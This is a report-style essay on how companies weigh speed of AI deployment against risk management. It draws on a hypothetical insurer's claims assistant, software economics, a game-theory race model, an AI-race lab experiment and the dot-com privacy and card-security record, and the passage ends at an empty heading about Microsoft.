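# Speed to market versus risk management in company AI adoption: lessons from the dot-com, cloud and big data booms

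## What does a company trade off when it deploys AI quickly?

A company that deploys AI quickly has less time to find out what could go wrong, but if it takes longer to investigate, rivals may get ahead. Companies faced the same choice with the commercial web, cloud computing and big data. A common account of those booms holds that companies rushed in and thought about risk afterwards.

A car insurer might have an AI system that answers the phone when a customer reports an accident. The system asks what happened, answers questions about the policy and files the claim. It has done well in tests, and the managers can launch it this month or test it for another quarter.

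Real insurers have been making this decision. In February 2026 Travelers (2026), a large US insurer, announced an AI Claim Assistant of this sort, built on OpenAI's models. State Farm announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that by November Allstate was planning a personal AI agent for its customers, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. A manager who reads the trade press has some reason to think that a quarter is a long time to wait.

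Speed to market means how soon a company puts a product or system into real use. The insurer is the deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its work or products, whether or not it built the system. OpenAI is the developer, a company that builds and releases AI models. The distinction matters because the two know different things. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, points out that a developer often has no information about how a customer will use its system, while a deployer may not notice that its own use brings risks the developer didn't consider. A developer can measure how often a model mishears a word, but only the insurer is placed to find out what happens when that word is the name of the street where a crash occurred.

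Legal categories do not exactly match this pair. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the original definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a "deployer" as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. But a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a "provider", the Act's term for those who develop systems and bring them to market. An insurer with a branded assistant built on someone else's model could well be both.

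Risk management means finding what could go wrong, judging how likely and how harmful it would be, and then reducing the risk, transferring it or accepting it. NIST and the EU Act both define risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The insurer might reduce the risk of a botched call by letting callers switch to a person, transfer part of the cost to its supplier by contract, and accept the remaining risk. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and the attempt diverts resources from the worst risks. It leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, but says that where severe harm is occurring or imminent, deployment should stop until the risk can be managed.

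A control is a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. NIST uses the word broadly, for any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk. Travelers had some controls in place on the first day. The assistant took only car damage claims, and callers could ask for a live specialist at any time. It also started in eight states and went countrywide within two months, according to a customer story that OpenAI (2026) published in June. Whatever the reason, starting in eight states meant that fewer callers could run into an early fault. This is a form of staged release, in which a company gives a few users access to a system and widens access as evidence comes in, so the insurer's managers have more than two options.

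A company that launches AI quickly often still needs the same controls, but retrofits some of them after launch, at a cost that is hard to predict beforehand. Suppose our insurer launches without a way to reach a person and adds one in month four. This may only require a change of settings, but it will cost much more if the company has already let go the staff who would have taken those calls.

### Who bears the loss

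Some of the losses from a bad launch fall on the company itself. It pays claims it did not owe, redoes work, answers to regulators, and perhaps suffers a security breach. Managers have a strong incentive to count these losses, and most business discussion of AI risk is about them.

Customers can lose money in ways that don't show up in the company's accounts. Travelers says that its assistant can "help customers make an informed decision about filing a claim", which is useful if the information is right. Suppose our insurer's assistant wrongly tells a caller that her policy does not cover the damage, and she gives up. She bears the loss herself, while the insurer saves a little money and has no claim on file and probably no complaint. An insurer that judged the launch by its own costs would count this call as a success.

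Losses can also fall on people who never dealt with the assistant, such as the other driver in the accident, whose side of the story the system may have recorded wrongly. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside the decision that causes it. NIST similarly notes that the communities an AI system may harm are not always its direct users. It is also harder for these people to complain, since they may not know that an AI system was involved.

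Finally, a company's AI failure can reduce trust in the technology as a whole. If one insurer's assistant fails in public, customers may become warier of other insurers' assistants, including well-tested ones. Several experiments suggest that people generalise in this way. In 13 preregistered studies of AI in government, with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) found that people generalised algorithms' failures more broadly than humans' failures. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an immoral act by one AI agent worsened people's moral judgments of AIs in general, but an immoral act by one human had no such effect on judgments of humans. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews this and similar work, including a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms,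 and describes such spillovers as robust.

The loss of trust after a failure may still depend on who was most directly involved. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked 219 participants to judge cases in which technicians worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the human less, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly. A sample of that size could miss a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that a human working between the AI and the customer takes the blame. A voice assistant that handles the whole call has no such human. An insurer that causes a loss of general trust bears only a fraction of that loss and its competitors bear the rest, so this is an externality too. The value of a company's own reputation for reliability is a separate matter.

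### What waiting costs

Delay also carries risk, because an insurer that waits keeps taking calls in the old way, which has faults of its own. OpenAI reports that a catastrophe can bring Travelers more than 100,000 claims within days, roughly a fifteenth of the 1.5 million or so it received in the whole of the previous year. Some of these customers have nowhere to sleep or no way to get to work, and no call centre of ordinary size can answer them all promptly. The home insurer Hippo says it has made first contact with customers in under two hours on average since it introduced an AI claims system, according to EMARKETER's *Hippo debuts AI-driven claims workflow*.

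These figures come from companies with something to sell, and they don't measure how often the AI makes mistakes. According to OpenAI, 85 to 90% of customers who use the Travelers assistant complete their filing through it, but a completed filing can still contain a mistake. A more useful measure would compare how often the assistant gets a claim wrong with how often the people who did the job before did. NIST calls this a human baseline and acknowledges that it is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently from humans.

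Whether a delay prevents harm depends partly on how often staff already make mistakes. Hypothetically, if the insurer takes 10,000 calls a month and its staff make a harmful error in 5% of them, while the assistant would make one in 3%, waiting for a quarter means 600 additional harmful errors. If the two percentages were reversed, launching now would cause the 600 additional errors. The distribution of errors matters as well as the average rate. Human errors tend to be scattered, while a fault in an AI system can recur on every call of a certain type until somebody spots it, so an assistant with a better error rate could still cause the larger single disaster.

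The extra quarter of testing can also reveal only so much. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled setting may differ from those that appear in real operation. Callers cry, phone from the side of a motorway, or have two policies and quote the wrong one. A month with a few hundred real callers, and a person listening in, might reveal more than three months of testing without them. This supports a small launch but not a countrywide one.

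### When is risk an "afterthought"?

The claim that companies treated risk as an afterthought is easy to make about any boom, because something always goes wrong and somebody always fixes it later. To be worth testing it needs a stricter meaning. Here a risk counts as an afterthought when all of the following hold:

- The company knew of the risk, or could have found it with the knowledge and means of the time.
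- The company launched the system without a control that matched that risk.
- The control came only after harm had occurred or outsiders had applied pressure.

Each condition for carelessness excludes some cases. A company that meets a hazard nobody could have foreseen is ignorant rather than careless, and that ignorance may not be a failing. A company that launches with an imperfect control for the right risk is not careless in this sense either, but a strong password policy does not excuse a company whose assistant misstates coverage, because it addresses a different risk. A company that launches with a gap and closes it on its own schedule, before anyone is hurt or complains, has put its controls in a sensible order.

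The method has a precedent outside computing. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards identified when the early warnings appeared and how people used the information or failed to use it. The first credible warning about asbestos, for example, dates from 1898. To guard against hindsight, the agency asked its authors to judge each case by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This report likewise counts a warning from the day someone could have read it.

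US insurers already face regulatory expectations for AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI on December 4, 2023 (NAIC, 2026). It says that existing insurance law applies to AI systems and sets expectations for testing and for oversight of outside suppliers. About 24 states had adopted it by March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026). In those states, an insurer that put an untested assistant on the phones today and began testing only after a scandal would fall short of the bulletin's expectations.

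Because the test relies on dates, it cannot distinguish a company that neglected a risk from one that weighed it, accepted it for good reasons and was unlucky. Where a record of that decision survives, "bad bet" is the fairer description. The evidence is also skewed, because risks that companies deal with before launch cause no scandal and often go unreported. The European Environment Agency had a similar problem with the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. It looked for false positives, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include, though edie mentions the Y2K computer bug as a candidate for later study. For the second volume (2013), the agency did examine false positives and concluded that they were rare compared with ignored warnings. That finding comes from health and environmental hazards, some of which took decades to appear,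 and may not hold for software, where a company can sometimes repair a fault within the day. The agency is rather cautious, but it also lists "paralysis by analysis" among the things to avoid.

### The three earlier booms

The dates that follow are rough starting points. For the web and big data, they mark when many companies began to adopt the technology, some years after the first software for it appeared. For the cloud, the date marks the launch of Amazon's first services, which other companies adopted widely only later.

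The commercial web grew quickly from about 1995, as companies began to use it to sell goods, carry advertising and deal with customers directly. That year, Amazon opened its online bookshop, and Netscape, which made the leading browser, sold shares to the public. Investors invested heavily in internet companies until share prices peaked in March 2000 and then collapsed.

Public cloud computing dates from about 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. Companies could now rent capacity and pay for what they used instead of buying and housing their own servers. Those that did also had to trust the provider with part of the work of keeping their data safe.

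Big data became fashionable from about 2010. The term covers data too large or varied for a conventional database, and software such as Hadoop that spreads the analysis over many machines. Companies could now afford to keep records of clicks, purchases and movements that they would once have thrown away, and they often kept them before they had a use for them.

The dot-com, cloud and big data booms were connected. The web produced much of the data, and many companies analysed it on rented cloud machines, so a failing in one boom could carry over into the next. Only the dot-com boom ended in a general crash. It is therefore better to ask whether companies treated a particular risk as an afterthought, such as stolen card numbers or a storage folder left open to the public, than to expect one answer for a whole boom.

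### What companies should do about it

People who accept all of this still disagree about how the insurer should choose. Some would launch early and fix problems as they appear, because real use exposes faults that testing does not. TechRadar's *CxOs need to heed the lessons of cloud transformation*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company Saviynt, leans this way, although its author also recalls that many cloud adopters underestimated the effects on privacy and compliance, and that some who held back did better. Others would build the controls first because customers prefer a company they trust, but this works only if customers can tell a careful insurer from a careless one and will pay more for it. Still others think no company can solve the problem alone, because an insurer that spends another quarter on testing may lose business to one that does not, unless regulators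 or common standards hold both to the same rule.

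## Why do companies deploy before they understand the risks?

A company can know that its product has faults, including some it has not found, and still have good reason to expect a profit from launching it. Economists and computer scientists explained why for ordinary software well before the current wave of AI. Their reasoning fits some companies much better than others. An insurer that puts a barely tested assistant on its phone lines, for example, may just be careless.

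### The case for shipping on Tuesday

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecure software at least as much as bad engineering does. Security consultants used to complain that clients wanted only as much security as a week and $10,000 would buy. Anderson thought this came from the way software markets work, not just from stupid management.

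The value of a program to one user often depends on how many other people use it, which economists call a network effect. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first. The larger choice of programs drew more buyers to the PC, which drew more developers, until the Mac had lost most markets. The first copy of a program may also cost millions and the next almost nothing, so companies that compete on price alone drive the price towards zero. Switching costs give companies another way to keep customers, because those who have bought compatible programs and learned to use them lose money if they leave. Anderson cites a result that the value of a customer base should equal what it would cost all those customers to move to a competitor. If 100,000 customers would each lose $50 by leaving, the base is worth $5 million.

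Markets with network effects often favour the company that wins customers first. That company can repair a faulty product later, while a late entrant may find few customers left to win, even if its product is sound. Anderson gives the name "the Microsoft philosophy" to the resulting attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He calls it "perfectly rational behaviour" in many markets with network effects, though cynics attribute it to Bill Gates's character.

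Security suffers more than most other qualities when companies rush to market. A company that wants to dominate a market has to attract the people who write programs for its platform, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson argues that this is why Microsoft sold Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Buyers also struggle to tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with equal numbers of good cars, worth $3,000, and bad cars, worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are for sale, at $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends extra months on security may be unable to charge more for its software.

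Anderson supports the argument with examples rather than data, and he acknowledges that economists dispute parts of the theory of network effects. The argument also fits a company selling a platform, such as AI tools that other companies build on, much better than it fits our insurer. A policyholder gains nothing when other policyholders use the same claims assistant, and drivers can change insurer when their policy comes up for renewal. Only the point about copying fully applies, since an assistant that can take one call can take thousands. An insurer in a hurry may be responding to other pressures, such as investors who follow the crowd or the appeal of a fashionable technology.

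### One repair for every copy

Releasing a product before it is ready makes sense only if the company can afford to fix it later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that weighs the benefit of releasing early with bugs against the cost of fixing them afterwards. It assumes that a patch, once written, costs almost nothing to send to every customer. If writing the patch costs $1 million, that comes to $100 per customer with 10,000 customers and 10 cents with 10 million. By contrast, a carmaker that has to spend $100 on every faulty car pays $1 million to repair 10,000 cars and $1 billion to repair 10 million.

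A software company has an incentive to release early with more bugs and patch them once the market has grown. In one model, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist that sells physical goods at comparable cost, but also spends more on support afterwards.

Surprisingly, Arora and colleagues find that the monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that customers gain from having a useful product sooner, even with bugs, but the seller cannot capture all of that gain in the price, so it gives too little weight to the delay. Our insurer would make the same mistake if it held the assistant back to polish it while its staff got more claims wrong than the assistant did.

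In an earlier version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second company to their model of a monopolist. They found that the company whose product offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in patching. Since the monopolist released too late, some of the haste caused by competition may be welcome. Competition can also affect patching times. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied security flaws shared by several vendors and found that the time a vendor took to patch depended on its rivals, and even on companies in other markets whose products had the same flaw.

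Whether the model fits an AI assistant depends on how much of the harm a repair can undo. A patch can stop the insurer's assistant from misstating coverage in future calls, but it doesn't help callers who have already given up on valid claims unless the insurer reviews past calls to find them. A company that counts only the cost of the patch will underestimate the cost of early release. Where faults also hurt people who never bought the product, the best release date for society is later, possibly later than the one a monopolist would choose.

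### A game for two insurers

Two companies may both launch even when both would be better off testing. Suppose two insurers each decide whether to launch an assistant now or test it for another quarter. If both test or both launch, neither gets ahead and each earns $10 million. If only one launches, it earns $16 million and the other earns $4 million. An insurer that launches also bears an expected loss, L, from whatever goes wrong.

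| One insurer's profit | Its rival tests | Its rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 10 | 4 |
| It launches | 16 − L | 10 − L |

If its rival tests, an insurer earns more by launching when 16 − L is more than 10. If its rival launches, it earns more by launching when 10 − L is more than 4. Both conditions hold when L is below 6. With L at 4, for example, launching earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival launches. So both insurers launch and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Smarter managers would not change the outcome, because launching is each insurer's best choice whatever the other does.

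L is only the insurer's share of the harm. Suppose each launch causes expected harm of 12, of which the insurer bears a third and customers and strangers bear the other 8. L is then 4, both insurers launch, and together they cause 16 of harm to other people. An insurer that had to bear all 12 would test instead. Against a rival that tests, it would earn 10 by testing and 4 by launching. Against a rival that launches, it would earn 4 by testing and lose 2 by launching. Insurers switch to testing once they bear more than half of the harm, which is why legal liability appeals to many people as a remedy.

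Cash machines provide some evidence that the share matters. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, Anderson reports, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, though they spent it better. Banking also differs between countries in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

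But making a company pay for its faults does not always slow it down. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) models vendors that run software for their customers over the internet, which is how many AI assistants reach their users. In the model, such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. It still does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them, and it makes a larger profit. In the game for two insurers, only L changes, but a vendor that starts hosting its software changes its whole business, and the other changes can outweigh a larger L.

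The game also leaves out any benefit from having the assistant sooner, since the two insurers share 20 before losses whatever they do. Suppose instead that customers like the assistant and each insurer earns 13 before losses if both launch. If L is below 3, both insurers do better by launching than by testing. If L is between 3 and 6, the dilemma returns. If L is between 6 and 9, each insurer does best to copy the other, so a rumour about a rival's plans could start a race that neither wants.

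In all these versions the insurers know what L is, but a company that launches before it understands the risks doesn't. If L is equally likely to be 1 or 9 and the other numbers are the original ones, the average loss is 5, so launching looks worthwhile. An insurer that knew the loss would be 9 would hold back, but it has to test to find that out, and its rival may launch while it tests.

### A race in the laboratory

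Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of roughly this kind. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

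The winner of the race could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected unsafe play to be related to a person's taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 people in the main regressions, the 90% and 60% groups both chose unsafe about 56% of the time. After seeing the early results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk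 of 10%, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. People seemed to take more risks when risk was very low, but the groups may have differed in other ways, since about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose the unsafe option when their rival had just done so. In one of the main models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. This fits the version of the game in which each insurer copies the other. The link is weaker, and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a supplementary model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The finding needs to be repeated in an experiment designed to test it.

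The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often when both players had chosen the safe one in the previous round, but this effect was significant only in models that accounted for a player's first move. The idea is still plausible. In *Quality, Pricing, and Release Time*, Feng, Jiang and Liu modelled a new software vendor entering a market against an established one, and found that the newcomer should release at once if its product is much worse than the incumbent's.

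The size of the prize probably also mattered a good deal. Under the rules, a race lasts nine rounds on average. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who chooses unsafe once in a race of that length wins outright and, even in the 90% group, runs only a 10% risk of a setback. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. Few markets reward a half-step lead so heavily, and the car insurance market surely doesn't.

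A game like this cannot show how often companies behave the same way. A person playing alone for £2 has no board, lawyers or regulator, and no reputation to lose. Every group faced a rival, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of having one. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a bad product falls on other people. Perhaps most important here, participants could see their own risk on the screen in every round, so we can learn something from their choices about accepting a known risk under pressure, but very little about launching a product without knowing the risk.

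Evidence from real work is harder to find, though competition among scientists offers some. *Racing to Release* (2026), a paper on the pressure on developers of open AI models to release quickly, draws on a study of structural biologists. Teams working on similar protein structures at the same time compete to be first, and the quality of a published structure can be measured objectively. The study found that this competition could shorten the time a project had to mature and lower the quality of the result. The biologists were competing for credit instead of profit, but they had real careers at stake.

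### Inside the company

The analysis so far treats each company as a single decision-maker, but in practice a manager decides, and her interests can differ from the company's. Suppose the insurer bears the full harm of 12, so it should test, but the manager's bonus reflects all of the revenue from a launch and only 4 of the harm. She then has the same incentives as a company that bears a third of the harm, so she launches without testing. This can happen if companies judge managers on launches and the harm from failures appears later and falls on another department.

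There is decent evidence that technology companies reward launches. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at such companies. Product managers controlled the time and resources, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often came for an ethics review when they had already trained a model and were about to release it, which left little time for changes. Anyone who wanted to slow a product down needed very strong numbers. One intern was assigned to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it, but could not recall seeing any. Another interviewee called pushing loudly for more restraint "a risky thing to do".

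People whose job is to raise objections may notice obstruction more than others do, and many of those the researchers approached declined to take part. But product managers, who are on the other side of these arguments, describe similar incentives. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

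A much larger share, 77%, said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. That figure may be a little high, since 27% said they faced no obstacles and some people must have ticked both boxes. Still, it suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. The manager who complained about promotions also said that many people did not know what to test or why.

The most common precaution in the survey was protecting private data, at 47%. The rarest, at 14%, was adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, although it is perhaps the best of these precautions for discovering an unknown fault. Some respondents worked in marketing or design and would not normally run such tests. But Smith and colleagues found that people whose employers gave clear incentives were more likely to report adversarial testing and audits. They were not significantly more likely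 to report protecting private data, which an employee can do without delaying a launch. This is a correlation, and a company that cares about safety may well provide both the incentives and the tests.

Evidence that somebody else pays for the failures is less direct. Some product managers told Smith and colleagues that they assumed other teams had already checked whether an AI tool was responsible to use. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem". AI ethics teams often could not stop a launch. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) lists a lack of authority over product decisions among their difficulties, and describes how their work narrows to matters that regulators cover or soon will, problems that affect large groups of users, and crises that have already begun. These findings show that responsibility is divided, but finding out whose budget suffers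 when a product fails would require access to companies' internal accounts.

According to ProPublica, a Microsoft engineer named Andrew Harris discovered a security flaw in a widely used product in 2016 and pleaded with the company for several years to address it, but Microsoft dismissed his warnings and told him it would work on a long-term alternative. His temporary fix required customers to turn off a popular feature that let them reach nearly all their work programs with a single logon, and they would have noticed the loss the same day. Harris left in August 2020, before the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers exploited the flaw.

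The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, later criticized Microsoft more broadly after investigating a separate attack in 2023, in which Chinese hackers read the emails of senior US officials. The Board found that the attack was preventable, according to Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). It also found a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. However, investigators are likely to find fault with a company's culture after a disaster, and neither case shows how Microsoft rewarded the managers concerned.

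Managers also change jobs. The intern who went looking for proof had three bosses in three months because his company reorganised its teams so often. At a similar rate, few of the people who approve a launch will still be running the product when someone finds a fault four years later.

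## Was risk an afterthought in the dot-com boom?

Many dot-com companies treated customer privacy and the safety of stored card numbers as afterthoughts. They mostly took more care with card numbers sent over the internet, because they expected few people to shop online without that protection. Microsoft, whose software ran some of their servers, is harder to judge. As before, a risk counts as an afterthought if it was knowable, had no matching control at launch, and got one only after harm or outside pressure.

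### What websites told their customers

Companies could have known about the privacy risk. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published a report on computer records and citizens' rights, and government agencies in North America and Europe later developed its principles further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, reduced them to four. A company should tell people what it collects and how it will use it (notice), let them refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct their data (access), and take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and safe (security).

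In March 1998, 40 FTC staff spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 websites for any statement about personal data. The agency surveyed websites again in February and March 2000, this time only those with at least 39,000 visitors a month, according to its *Privacy Online* (2000).

| Sample | Sites | Collected personal data | Posted any privacy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, all US commercial sites | 674 | 92% | 14% |
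| 1998, most popular sites | 111 | 97% | 71% |
| 2000, random sample of busier sites | 335 | 97% | 88% |
| 2000, most popular sites | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The rise from 14% to 88% exaggerates the improvement, since the 2000 sample left out sites with few visitors. Among the most popular sites, which allow a fairer comparison, the share rose from 71% to 100%. Staff also gave credit for any statement, even "This is a Secure Order Form".

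In 2000 the staff also read the statements they found. Only 20% of the sites in the random sample that collected personal data implemented all four principles at least in part, compared with 42% of the most popular sites. Of the 212 children's sites that staff examined for the 1998 survey, 89% collected personal data from children, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it.

A majority of the commissioners asked Congress to make the four principles compulsory. Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called their report "embarrassingly flawed". His best point was that staff had scored what companies wrote on their sites without checking what they did with the data. A company could guard its records well and never mention it. Staff also gave a site credit for choice only if it let customers refuse both marketing messages and the sharing of their data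 with other companies. Swindle calculated that if either had been enough, the 20% would have been 27% and the 42% would have been 63%. He also complained that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits.

Even by Swindle's more generous scoring, nearly three-quarters of the collectors in the random sample did not meet decades-old principles. Some had an excuse, because letting customers inspect their records is complicated and the FTC accepted that "reasonable access" might occasionally mean no access. But Swindle himself thought that notice was unlikely to cost much, and 45% of the collectors did not meet the FTC's standard for it.

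It is harder to prove that companies improved because of outside pressure. Swindle credited industry, noting that IBM, Microsoft and Disney had committed to advertising only with partners that posted good privacy policies. But the FTC had been studying online privacy since 1995. It asked Congress for a children's privacy law in 1998, Congress passed one that year, and the agency told everyone else it would keep watching. Companies that acted voluntarily under those conditions were at least partly responding to pressure.

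They may also have had a commercial reason to act sooner. The FTC cited an estimate that privacy fears had cost online retailers up to $2.8 billion in sales in 1999, when estimates of total online retail sales ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. The figure came from the research firm Forrester, which reported that worried shoppers spent 21% less online than unworried ones. Forrester published it in September, before the year was over, and did not explain the calculation. Swindle's staff called the firm and learned that the 21% was based on what shoppers said they had spent over three months. Worried shoppers may also have spent less for other reasons, such as being new to the internet. Swindle added that people afraid to buy something online would probably buy it in an ordinary shop, so the economy lost much less than $2.8 billion. Online retailers would still have lost those sales.

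### Toysmart's promise

A privacy statement also does not protect customers if the company breaks it. Toysmart, an online toy shop in which Disney held a majority stake, had promised since September 1999 that customers' information would "never be shared with a third party". It displayed the seal of TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified privacy policies. Toysmart collected a lot of information, including the names and birthdates of customers' children.

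On May 22, 2000, Toysmart announced that it was closing, and soon advertised its customer list for sale. Disney had invested more than $50 million in the company, according to the Chicago Sun-Times (2000), but a dot-com that had spent its money trying to grow fast could have little of value left to sell besides its customer list. TRUSTe alerted the FTC (2000), which sued Toysmart on July 10. Toysmart's lawyers argued that privacy policies did not apply to bankrupt online retailers.

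The FTC (2000) agreed a settlement later that month. Toysmart could sell the list only along with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that would honour the original policy. The commissioners approved it three to two. Swindle, who had opposed a general privacy law in May, also voted against this deal. He thought that a company should keep its word and that "'never' really means never".

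The bankruptcy judge declined to set conditions before any bids came in, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Toysmart.com*, and no buyer appeared. Bronski, Chen and colleagues (2001) reported in *FTC vs. Toysmart* that a Disney subsidiary agreed in January 2001 to pay $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The list held 250,000 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid*, so the price was 20 cents a name.

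Toysmart had a control, but it suited the risks of a shop that hopes to keep its customers and so has a reason to keep its promises to them. Once a shop is bankrupt, it has no future sales to protect, and its creditors want the money from selling its data. Any start-up can foresee that it might fail, and Toysmart could have prepared by collecting less data or arranging for it to be deleted if the company closed. Protection against a sale came only when the FTC sued, so Toysmart meets all three conditions. Other dot-coms were probably no better prepared. *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* (2000) cited a prediction that the pressure to make a profit would lead many of them to sell data.

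### Card numbers on the wire and on the disk

Even in online payments, security sometimes came after launch. Net Market, a start-up run by recent graduates from a house in New Hampshire, sold CDs, flowers and books for several months without encryption. On August 11, 1994, a man in Philadelphia paid it $12.48 plus shipping for a Sting CD, using a program that encrypted his Visa number. *Attention Shoppers* (Lewis, 1994) described this as apparently the first retail sale on the internet to use strong, readily available encryption. Lewis reported no harm from the earlier sales. The director of CommerceNet, an industry group working on a rival system, told him that most companies wanted security before they made any major commitment to online trade.

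Netscape made encryption routine. It gave its browser away and hoped to sell server software to shops, which would need it only if people felt safe typing in their card numbers. So Netscape built encryption, under the name SSL, into the browser and the server software, both of which it controlled. According to Columbia University's lecture *TLS*, SSL was architecturally the worst of the available designs, and its one advantage was that Netscape could build it. Encrypting all of a computer's traffic would have required help from the makers of operating systems, who had no reason to give it to an unknown start-up. Digitally signed purchases would have given merchants proof of what a customer had ordered, but they depended on banks, which did not yet understand online trade. Netscape never released the first version of SSL, brought out the second in 1995 and replaced that a year later to fix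 security flaws.

Netscape could also advertise its encryption. Unlike the buyers in Anderson's used-car market, shoppers could follow a simple rule and avoid any shop without a secure server. *Web Security and Commerce*, an O'Reilly book, describes this message as important for selling online shopping to the public, but somewhat misleading. US law already limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, and banks often waived even that, so encryption mainly protected banks and merchants. When the book came out, nobody had publicly reported the theft of a card number in transit, encrypted or not.

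The merchant's computer was an easier target for thieves because it kept card numbers on its hard disk after each sale. Someone who broke in could take them all at once, and SSL did nothing to prevent this. In December 1999 a thief who called himself Maxus demanded $100,000 from the owner of CD Universe, an online music shop with about 300,000 card numbers on file. The company refused to pay. On Christmas Day Maxus began giving the numbers away on a website, and he had given away 25,000 by the time the site closed, according to Time's *Extortion on the Internet*.

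*E-Commerce Vulnerabilities* (2001), an advisory from the FBI's infrastructure protection centre (NIPC), reported that organised groups had stolen more than a million card numbers from American companies by March 2001. The thieves got in through flaws in Windows NT, an operating system that many shops ran on their servers. Microsoft had been publishing free patches for these flaws since 1998, but the victims had not installed them.

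Companies that left their servers unpatched for that long easily meet the first two conditions. The third holds for the industry as a whole. Visa and MasterCard started separate security programmes for merchants in 2001, according to O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*. A common standard followed in December 2004, more than ten years after the sale of the Sting CD. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) requires merchants to store as little card data as possible, make stored card numbers unreadable and install security patches within a month. Shops had been quick to protect the part of a purchase that worried their customers, but not the part customers could not see.

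### Microsoft stops work on Windows

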